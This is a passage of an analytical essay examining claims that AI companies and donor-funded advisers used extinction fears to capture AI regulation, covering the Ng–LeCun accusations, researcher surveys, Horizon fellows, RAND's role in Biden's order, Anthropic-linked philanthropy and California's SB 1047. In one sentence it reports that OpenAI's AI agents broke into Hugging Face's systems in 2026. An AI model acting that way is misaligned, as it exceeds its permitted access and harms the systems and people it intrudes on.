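Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that summer, and restrictions on open weights would have hurt it more than OpenAI. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that Meta wanted its models to become a standard base for AI applications, as Google's Android had for phones, and to earn money from services around them. In June, LeCun and company executives had also signed a letter challenging the EU's planned AI rules, according to Lincoln Daily News.

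The Decoder nevertheless thought LeCun was speaking from conviction, since he could choose his employer and may have started Meta's open strategy himself. His scepticism dated back to at least 2014, when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, invited Elon Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings about extinction, and brought LeCun and other researchers as support. The Obsolete Newsletter, which takes this account from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, reports that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. In this case, a large company feared that the warnings would lead to regulation.

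Ng's interests were more varied. Stanford eCorner's *The Near Future of AI* (2023) introduced him as the managing general partner of AI Fund, a studio that builds AI start-ups, and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI. He also chaired the online education company Coursera. In his Halloween letter, he complained that fear of extinction was putting students off the field, and gave the example of students taking courses from Kira Learning, an AI Fund company. Fewer students would hurt a business that teaches AI, and restrictions on open models would raise costs for many start-ups.

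But Ng's investments do not fully explain the rules he favoured. He wanted governments to regulate applications, such as medical devices and loan underwriting, rather than the underlying models. In UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Andrew Ng In Conversation with Toby Walsh*, he said that AI Fund often finds its opportunities in applications. Some of his companies would therefore have fallen under the rules he supported, although he wanted the heaviest duties to apply to companies with the most users.

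The accusers could also cite a memo by a Google researcher that leaked in May 2023. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quoted the memo's warning that open-source AI had been "quietly eating our lunch". The memo is good evidence that someone at Google saw open models as a commercial threat, but it is not evidence of a plan to regulate them. Its author advised Google to work with open-source developers.

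### How the accused replied

Hinton answered Ng on 31 October. He said Ng was calling the idea of extinction a Big Tech conspiracy, and offered his own departure from Google as a counterexample: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." This is good evidence that Hinton wasn't speaking for Big Tech, since he had left one of the companies that supposedly benefited. But he was 75 and retiring, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. His departure also doesn't refute Ng, who had accused some companies of spreading fear but had not claimed that everyone who worried was working for them.

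In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), Bengio replied that LeCun did not know whether AI would be safe because "nobody knows". He noted that LeCun himself thought AI might reach human-level abilities within a few years to a few decades. Bengio agreed with LeCun that it would be dangerous for a few companies to control AI. He ranked the concentration of power as the second problem, after existential risk, and wanted governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies. The two men disagreed about whether extinction was likely enough to justify rules that might help a few companies gain that control.

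The week before, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other experts had proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Such a rule would require the same share from small and large developers, so it would do little to protect large companies from competition. The group also thought governments should be prepared to license exceptionally capable future models, which is closer to what LeCun feared.

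Hassabis denied the charge in a CNBC interview reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering’ claim*. He said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and described three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation, misuse by bad actors, and the difficulty of controlling much more capable systems. He wanted to discuss regulation well before such systems arrived.

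Hassabis's answer did not address LeCun's main concern. He said that misuse raised questions about the "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems", on which open and closed developers have opposing interests. DeepMind was also closely informing the British government's approach before the summit, which gave it influence but doesn't show which rules it wanted. Altman said even less. Asked at Cambridge about Ng's comments, he replied "I respectfully disagree", according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Sam Altman debacle reflects a wider debate over AI safety*.

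### What technology executives have said about extinction

If fear of extinction from AI served Big Tech, its leaders should have been eager to spread it. At the end of 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, tested this by collecting what executives at the world's most valuable technology companies had said. Musk was the only current head of such a company who had said explicitly that AI could end humanity.

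Most of the others played down the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called them overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia may have gained more from AI than any other company, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but did not answer a question about extinction. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception because he named the loss of human control as a possible downside. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement.

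Some of these attitudes predate ChatGPT by years. Huddleston (2017) reported in *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'* that John Giannandrea, then Google's head of search and AI, complained of a "huge amount of unwarranted hype" about AI.

The statements show that not all of the industry promotes fear, but Ng had accused only the companies that would rather not compete with open source. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models, and Meta publishes its weights, so neither had much to gain from strict licensing. Their executives' lack of alarm may have helped their businesses as much as Altman's warnings helped his. Microsoft fits this explanation less well. It was OpenAI's largest backer and would have benefited if OpenAI were protected from competitors, yet Nadella dismissed the danger.

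In June 2015, as he was co-founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he did not think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. A commenter on the Obsolete article suggested that Altman had used the fear of extinction to win money and support for OpenAI, then stopped raising it when safety conflicted with profit. The article's author largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed his warnings in 2015.

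That claim is about a fundraising motive, and it could be true even if Altman never wanted any rule. It is also hard to test, because a sincere person whose fears eased as the technology developed would have much the same record. Public positions have kept shifting since 2024. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) described Musk as having "consistently painted a utopian picture of AI's future".

### Alexander's essay and the survey of researchers

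In October 2026, after the labs' warnings had grown louder, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) addressed the claims that companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or capture regulators, and called them all "clearly false". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is not a neutral observer, because he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that experts with no ties to big companies are just as concerned, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots "would be incredibly dumb."

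His main evidence about independent experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Seventy-two percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

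Grace explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 survey as the example. Her team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, offered them payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. The team randomly assigned them different versions of the extinction question. For the version with no time limit or further conditions, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. Other versions produced medians of 5% or 10%, so the 2024 figure could reflect growing concern or just the wording of the question.

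People who already feared AI may have been more likely to respond, but this does not seem to explain the result, because respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts had found the same median for extremely bad outcomes in its 2016 survey, when OpenAI was less than a year old and Anthropic did not exist. Companies may have amplified the fear since then, but the surveys make it unlikely that they created it among researchers.

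The answers are weak evidence about the danger. About 85% of those invited did not take part, "severe disempowerment" covers outcomes short of extinction, and Grace describes the forecasts as rough estimates. Ng objects to averaging opinions at all, because people tend to overestimate very unlikely catastrophes. These problems matter less for the motive claim, which depends on what researchers believe rather than whether they are right.

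Alexander's phrase "just as concerned" is stronger than the published comparison supports. In 2023, the median was at least 5% among both industry and university respondents, which shows substantial worry in both groups but doesn't establish that they were equally worried. Few of the industry respondents can have been running a frontier lab.

Better evidence comes from people who stood to lose money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he risked losing about $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Neither could expect to profit from rules that protected his former company from competitors. Their departures suggest that the concern inside the labs was more than marketing, though they don't show what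 any chief executive believes.

### Warnings that came before the companies

On 27 October 2013, almost exactly ten years before LeCun accused him of lobbying, Amodei debated strategy with staff and supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. The transcript runs to 62 pages, and the participants included MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander points out that Amodei was not then employed in technology. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic more than seven years later. Amodei is therefore very unlikely to have invented his worry about AI to protect a company.

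His record from 2017 is more ambiguous, because by then he worked at OpenAI. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped to get organisations developing AI to cooperate, because he feared an arms race in which they would neglect safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how to raise more money and win.

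Alexander treats the episode as evidence of sincerity. Brockman's reaction supports him, since Brockman was focused on competition and saw no commercial use for the plan. But a coalition of leading labs backed by an international authority is also close to what Andreessen would call a cartel. Even if Amodei wanted it purely for safety, it could have made it harder for newcomers to compete.

Early statements also support the sceptics' sincerity. Alexander notes that LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. But LeCun was helping Zuckerberg argue against Musk's warnings in 2014, long before he had that company, though he already worked for Facebook. If Amodei's early consistency shows that he didn't invent his fear for gain, LeCun's is similar evidence that he didn't invent his lack of fear.

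### Sincere belief and later lobbying

The obvious argument for Alexander's view that a plot would be dumb is that a company cannot control what legislators do after it tells them its product may kill everyone. They might ban the product instead of licensing it, and customers might leave. But firms sometimes gain from limits on what they sell, as DuPont stood to when it endorsed controls on CFCs. Warnings about future models also carry less commercial risk than warnings about current ones, and Altman had proposed licences mainly for future models.

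Alexander's evidence about experts and founders is mostly about what they believe, but the accusation of regulatory capture doesn't require them to be insincere. LeCun had already granted in 2023 that some of the executives were genuinely worried, and he made a similar charge against Anthropic in 2025. A founder who fears AI may sincerely conclude that only careful companies, including their own, should build it, and lobby for rules that keep others out, perhaps with more determination because they are sincere.

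In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led body whose tests could become compulsory for all frontier models, open or closed (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). As with Altman's licence, the effect on rivals would depend on the tests, including whether developers of open-weight models could pass them.

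## Donor-funded AI advisers in Washington

In October 2023, about two weeks before Ng and LeCun made their accusations, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophic AI risk, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization's founders and many of its early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others, and whose members worried about advanced AI years before most people did.

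The advisers worked inside government offices and did not campaign in public. Critics still suspected them of serving OpenAI and Anthropic because the advisers' funders had links to both companies.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then running Congress's inquiry into AI rules. The three senators who helped him most, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Blumenthal, who had chaired Altman's 2023 hearing and since published a licensing plan with Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security,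 and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

The money reached the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that began as an Open Philanthropy project. Its executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, take about ten weeks of part-time policy training. They then talk to think tanks and government offices, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. Most fellows received a base salary of $105,000, far less than they could have earned in the private sector.

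The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. According to Horizon's review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*, its programmes had helped more than 150 people into technology policy in three years.

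The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a university or non-profit to lend an employee to a federal agency and keep paying their salary. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) describes the law as covering some executive branch officials, while Lazzaro and the Examiner describe it as also covering congressional fellows. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that these loans had advantages, but that the government's personnel office lacked complete data and did not know how often agencies used them.

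Others used this law before AI safety advocates did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discussed an earlier Politico report about Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive with large investments in AI companies. His philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office.

Lazzaro called Open Philanthropy's influence covert, but "quiet" seems fairer, because Horizon published profiles of its fellows and Open Philanthropy described its grants on its website. Still, without central records, nobody outside government could easily tell how many advisers had donor funding or what they worked on.

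### The conflict-of-interest charge

Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million to support Horizon's 2022 class of fellows, and Good Ventures, a foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon's smaller supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. The two largest grants for 2024 listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which collects tax filings, were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage giving accounts for other people, and their filings don't show whose money they passed on, so it is hard to tell how much Horizon still depended on its first donors.

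Those donors had ties to two frontier labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then purely a non-profit. The grant brought no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz was later a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, so he stood to gain if the company prospered. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

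Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. "Industry" is not quite right, because a foundation funded mostly by Facebook shares paid the fellows, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, opposed the restrictions on open models that LeCun feared. But Stretton's basic objection is reasonable, because a conflict of interest can exist even if nobody has acted on it, and Moskovitz had a stake in a company that new AI rules would affect.

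Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen fellows for ideology and leaves their work to the offices that host them. Zwetsloot said Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the beginning, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. He also pointed out that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes quite critical of them. He had been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months.

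These rules would prevent a donor from giving fellows instructions, but a programme that grew out of Open Philanthropy could still attract applicants who already share its concerns and would bring them to their offices. However, a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation.

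Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive since 2023, later defended the broader strategy. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said of AI safety research groups that philanthropy could build up technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate, and that the experts it supported "could then get hired by the regulators down the line". He presented this as a public service, but he was also openly stating what the critics suspected, that the foundation hoped to supply some of the people who would write and enforce the rules.

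### RAND and Biden's executive order

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had been closely involved in drafting Biden's executive order on AI. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the findings in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety. A RAND spokesperson, however, described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023.

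In October, shortly before Biden signed his executive order on AI, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action".

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million the same month, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Muehlhauser recommended the gift, and Matheny divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. Cruz put Open Philanthropy's total AI grants to RAND that year at $16 million.

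Matheny was also one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. He was a trustee while RAND was helping with the order, but stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz incorrectly stated in September 2024 that Matheny still held the post. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so Matheny had no obvious financial motive, but holding both positions was still a poor arrangement because RAND was drafting rules for Anthropic and its competitors.

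RAND's drafts are the best evidence in this case that people with links to a lab influenced the text of a rule, but they don't show that a lab asked for that text, which the lobbying claim requires.

The text also did little to keep out competitors. Section 4 imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models and required owners of very large computing clusters to declare them, but nobody needed permission to train or release a model. For most models, the reporting duty began at 10^26 computing operations, more than any developer was then known to have used. A lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data could have affected some smaller developers, but the main burden would have fallen on OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and a few others. Most start-ups would have had nothing to report.

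Senator Ted Cruz thought the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would discourage innovation and protect established companies. Knowing who was training large models could also have made it easier for the government to require licenses later, but it never did. The order asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and in July 2024 the department advised against restricting them for now. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

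### Cruz's investigation

Cruz had begun asking about donor-funded staff in July 2024, when he wrote to four agencies, including the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he suspected that outside fellows had made up for a shortage of government staff. Federal agencies had hired only 150 people for AI work, yet the White House had said in April that they had completed all the tasks then due under the executive order.

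The question was fair, and it was hard to answer without the agencies' help because there were no central records. But Cruz had already concluded in his letter to the National Science Foundation that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside and advancing their own anti-competitive agenda" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

Cruz's evidence was that Schmidt and Moskovitz had paid the salaries of government staff, and that some officials had previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Neither donor was an AI company, although both had invested in AI companies. In the RAND letter, Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He did not cite any case of a donor giving instructions, or of a fellow inserting a provision that a lab had requested.

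Cruz had political reasons to press the charge. He opposed the executive order, and less than two months before a presidential election he sent RAND a letter that combined questions about AI with accusations that the administration had censored Americans. Politico also listed the Senate Commerce Committee among the places where fellows had worked.

Politico's sources had feared that attention to long-term risks would distract Congress "from more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms", so the fellows might help the labs by delaying regulation. Cruz, by contrast, thought the fellows were helping the labs by creating it. The funding and placements are consistent with either account, so we can't tell from them which, if either, is true.

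### Chip exports and the Buchanan documents

Another allegation concerned limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) described records the outlet had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, before joining RAND. He used the 1970 personnel law to bring in Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank he had founded. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding.

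Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan while he worked at the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Public money therefore covered his salary, unlike that of a donor-funded fellow, although Open Philanthropy had provided most of the funding for the institution he came from.

Buchanan helped design the chip restrictions, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. The Examiner reported that some people saw a conflict of interest in these connections. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethical requirement and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that Trump had also used the personnel law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with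 them, so the ties didn't prove anyone had dictated Buchanan's views.

The order of events also weakens the accusation. The administration announced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Anthropic had a product on sale. Anthropic's letter came more than two years later, and a company can support an existing rule that suits it without having had any part in creating it.

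The chip export controls probably helped Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese developers to compete. But they helped OpenAI, Google, Meta and any American start-up in the same way, so they did not protect Anthropic from domestic rivals. They also cost American chipmakers sales. The more obvious explanation for the controls is national security, which had support in both parties. Critics of the controls may still object that donors helped build up the think tanks that argued for them.

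Horizon fellows also worked on chip exports. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence bill.

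There is no public evidence that any of these advisers changed a specific rule to benefit a lab. RAND's work on the executive order comes closest, because its staff supplied text, but the resulting duties fell mainly on the largest developers. Blumenthal's licensing plan would have done more to protect established labs, but nobody has shown that his fellow wrote it, and Altman had already publicly recommended licensing to Blumenthal. Congress did not enact the plan.

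### The donors' growing stake in Anthropic

The financial links grew much larger after 2024. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

After the transfer, Moskovitz would no longer profit personally if Anthropic did well. But his charity would have more to give away, and the groups that relied on its grants would benefit.

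The size of this effect is uncertain. In a post on X in September 2026, Bass (2026) alleged that the stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. If that figure is right, a rule that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would cost the foundation about $770 million. Bass also claimed that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was "on Anthropic's payroll". His own account does not support this, because he describes money passing from Anthropic shares to a foundation, then to other organisations and finally to METR. That might give METR a reason to go easy on Anthropic, but it does not make Anthropic METR's employer.

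Some people moved from the funder to the lab as well. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in early 2025. That November, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving the foundation after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. It isn't surprising that people who worry about AI would work at a lab that says it shares their worry, but grant-makers and their grantees may have friends and former colleagues at a company they are supposed to judge, and may later work there themselves.

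Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put at $112 billion at the offering price. Employees may add much more. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that a programme for early hires had matched their donations three to one and that about half of the staff took part in donation matching.

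Anthropic also plans a public benefit fund holding 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the debut valuation. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company promises that the fund's equity will not pay for lobbying or political giving. That limit seems useful, but it would not normally cover grants to research groups or fellowships like Horizon's.

Little of this money has reached charities yet, since many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The Bull Moose Project, a campaign group, nevertheless counted the pledges in *The $43 Billion Machine*, which alleged that effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic had built a pipeline for left-leaning causes and AI regulation. By the group's own figures, $37.8 billion of the total had been promised but not yet given.

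The Bull Moose Project's description of the remaining $5.9 billion is also questionable. It attributes $3.9 billion of that to Coefficient Giving, which spends heavily on animal welfare and global health, with about half of its 2026 budget going to global health charities. The Bull Moose Project wants federal preemption of state AI laws, so it has an interest in portraying supporters of those laws as a partisan machine. When the New York Post repeated some of the figures, the commentary *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account deceptive.

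### Who pays for independent scrutiny

In 2026 some people within effective altruism raised a more serious concern about the money. They worried that Anthropic's founders and employees would become the main funders of the organisations meant to scrutinise Anthropic. Even without any threats from donors, groups whose work helped the company to continue safely might find it easier to raise money than groups that wanted the company to stop.

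A security incident in July 2026 showed how much independent scrutiny already relied on donors. OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days working at OpenAI's premises. Redwood had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that it was better than leaving companies to regulate themselves.

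TNW wrote that Coefficient's money had come overwhelmingly from Facebook, but that the next wave of AI safety philanthropy would come from shares in the labs. If those shares collapsed, money for scrutiny would shrink just when people might need it most. In the Redwood case, a foundation that owns Anthropic shares was paying a group to examine OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so a harsh report could have benefited the funder. I don't know of any evidence that this influenced Redwood's work, and OpenAI chose the investigators itself.

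SE Gyges (2026) raised related doubts about METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing the organization's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

Berger rejected the suggestion that his organisation was becoming an arm of one lab, telling Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, the New York Times reported that Moskovitz had repeatedly expressed concern on social media that the company, and AI generally, was advancing too quickly for society to control. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quoted the article, which noted that Moskovitz had once been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. His charity had a large stake in Anthropic, so his public criticism is some evidence that the investment hadn't silenced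 him.

His grantees are in a weaker position, because they can't replace a lost grant as easily as a billionaire can absorb a loss. A better test of their independence will be whether groups that recommend binding limits on Anthropic keep getting money once its employees can give away their shares. If such groups lose funding while gentler critics grow, that would suggest lab wealth was weakening oversight. That would be closer to corrosive capture than to the older charge that safety advocates want strict rules to keep out the labs' rivals.

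## California's SB 1047, 2024

The disputes of 2023 were mostly about proposals that nobody had yet drafted. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which addressed catastrophic AI risk. Companies now had to say whether they wanted specific rules, so their responses to the bill test the lobbying claim better than their general remarks about regulation do.

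Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the non-profit behind the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. Both houses passed the final version by large majorities in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

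### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but the $100 million threshold could rise only with inflation. Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

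Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. In the protocol, the developer had to explain how it would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model carried out with little human supervision. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

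Before release, the bill required the developer to carry out the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident and had to publish redacted copies of the protocol and the audit.

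Under the bill, developers themselves made the first judgment about whether a model was safe enough, so this was not licensing. The state's attorney general could sue them afterwards. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

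The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and planned a public cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups. A new nine-member board would approve changes to the threshold. One seat was for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, but no member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

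### Altered models and the amendments

Under the bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) became a "developer", with all of a developer's duties, only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A start-up that adapted a large open model for less than that had none of these duties, but the company that had released the model still had to take reasonable care that copies and altered versions would not cause critical harm.

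Wiener had narrowed the bill several times. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April also covered models trained with less computing power if they were likely to perform about as well as the largest ones. A small company with a clever method could have been covered by that test, much as it could have been by the capability threshold that Altman preferred in 2023. By June, the $100 million floor had replaced that test.

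The shutdown duty also changed, because developers cannot recall open weights. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported an early June amendment that excused models offered under a licence open to anyone. Later that month, the committee's draft defined a full shutdown as ending the operation of "a covered model" and of all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen's firm argued that the limit applied only to the derivatives, so a developer would have to be able to stop every copy of the original. That was a fair reading of the sentence. But the draft also counted unmodified copies as derivatives, which supported Wiener's view that the duty never reached copies in other people's hands. The final text removed the ambiguity by adding the word "controlled" to the covered model as well.

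The largest set of changes came in mid-August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, lists among them a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, the removal of a planned Frontier Model Division that would have overseen developers, and the removal of the penalty of perjury for false safety certificates. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. It also dropped penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor imminent danger.

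### Who supported and opposed it

Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, organised a letter against the bill in June. More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, and Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported that they feared the bill would "undermine competition". Meta wrote to Wiener the same month. In the letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the company complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a duty to meet testing standards that did not exist. Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

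Anthropic (2024) wrote on 23 July that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. On 2 August, Andreessen's firm, a16z, sent Wiener a 14-page attack on the bill (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), the fullest statement of the argument that SB 1047 would help big companies. On 21 August, after the bill was amended, OpenAI (2024) opposed it and Anthropic hesitantly endorsed it. Two days later, a coalition of trade groups complained in a letter that the amendments had left most of its concerns unanswered, beginning with "untenable liability risks" for developers. The letter was published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association whose members include Google and Meta.

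The academics split much as they had in 2023. Fortune (2024) listed Hinton and Bengio among the supporters, and Ng, LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the critics.

| Party | Position | Stated reason | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
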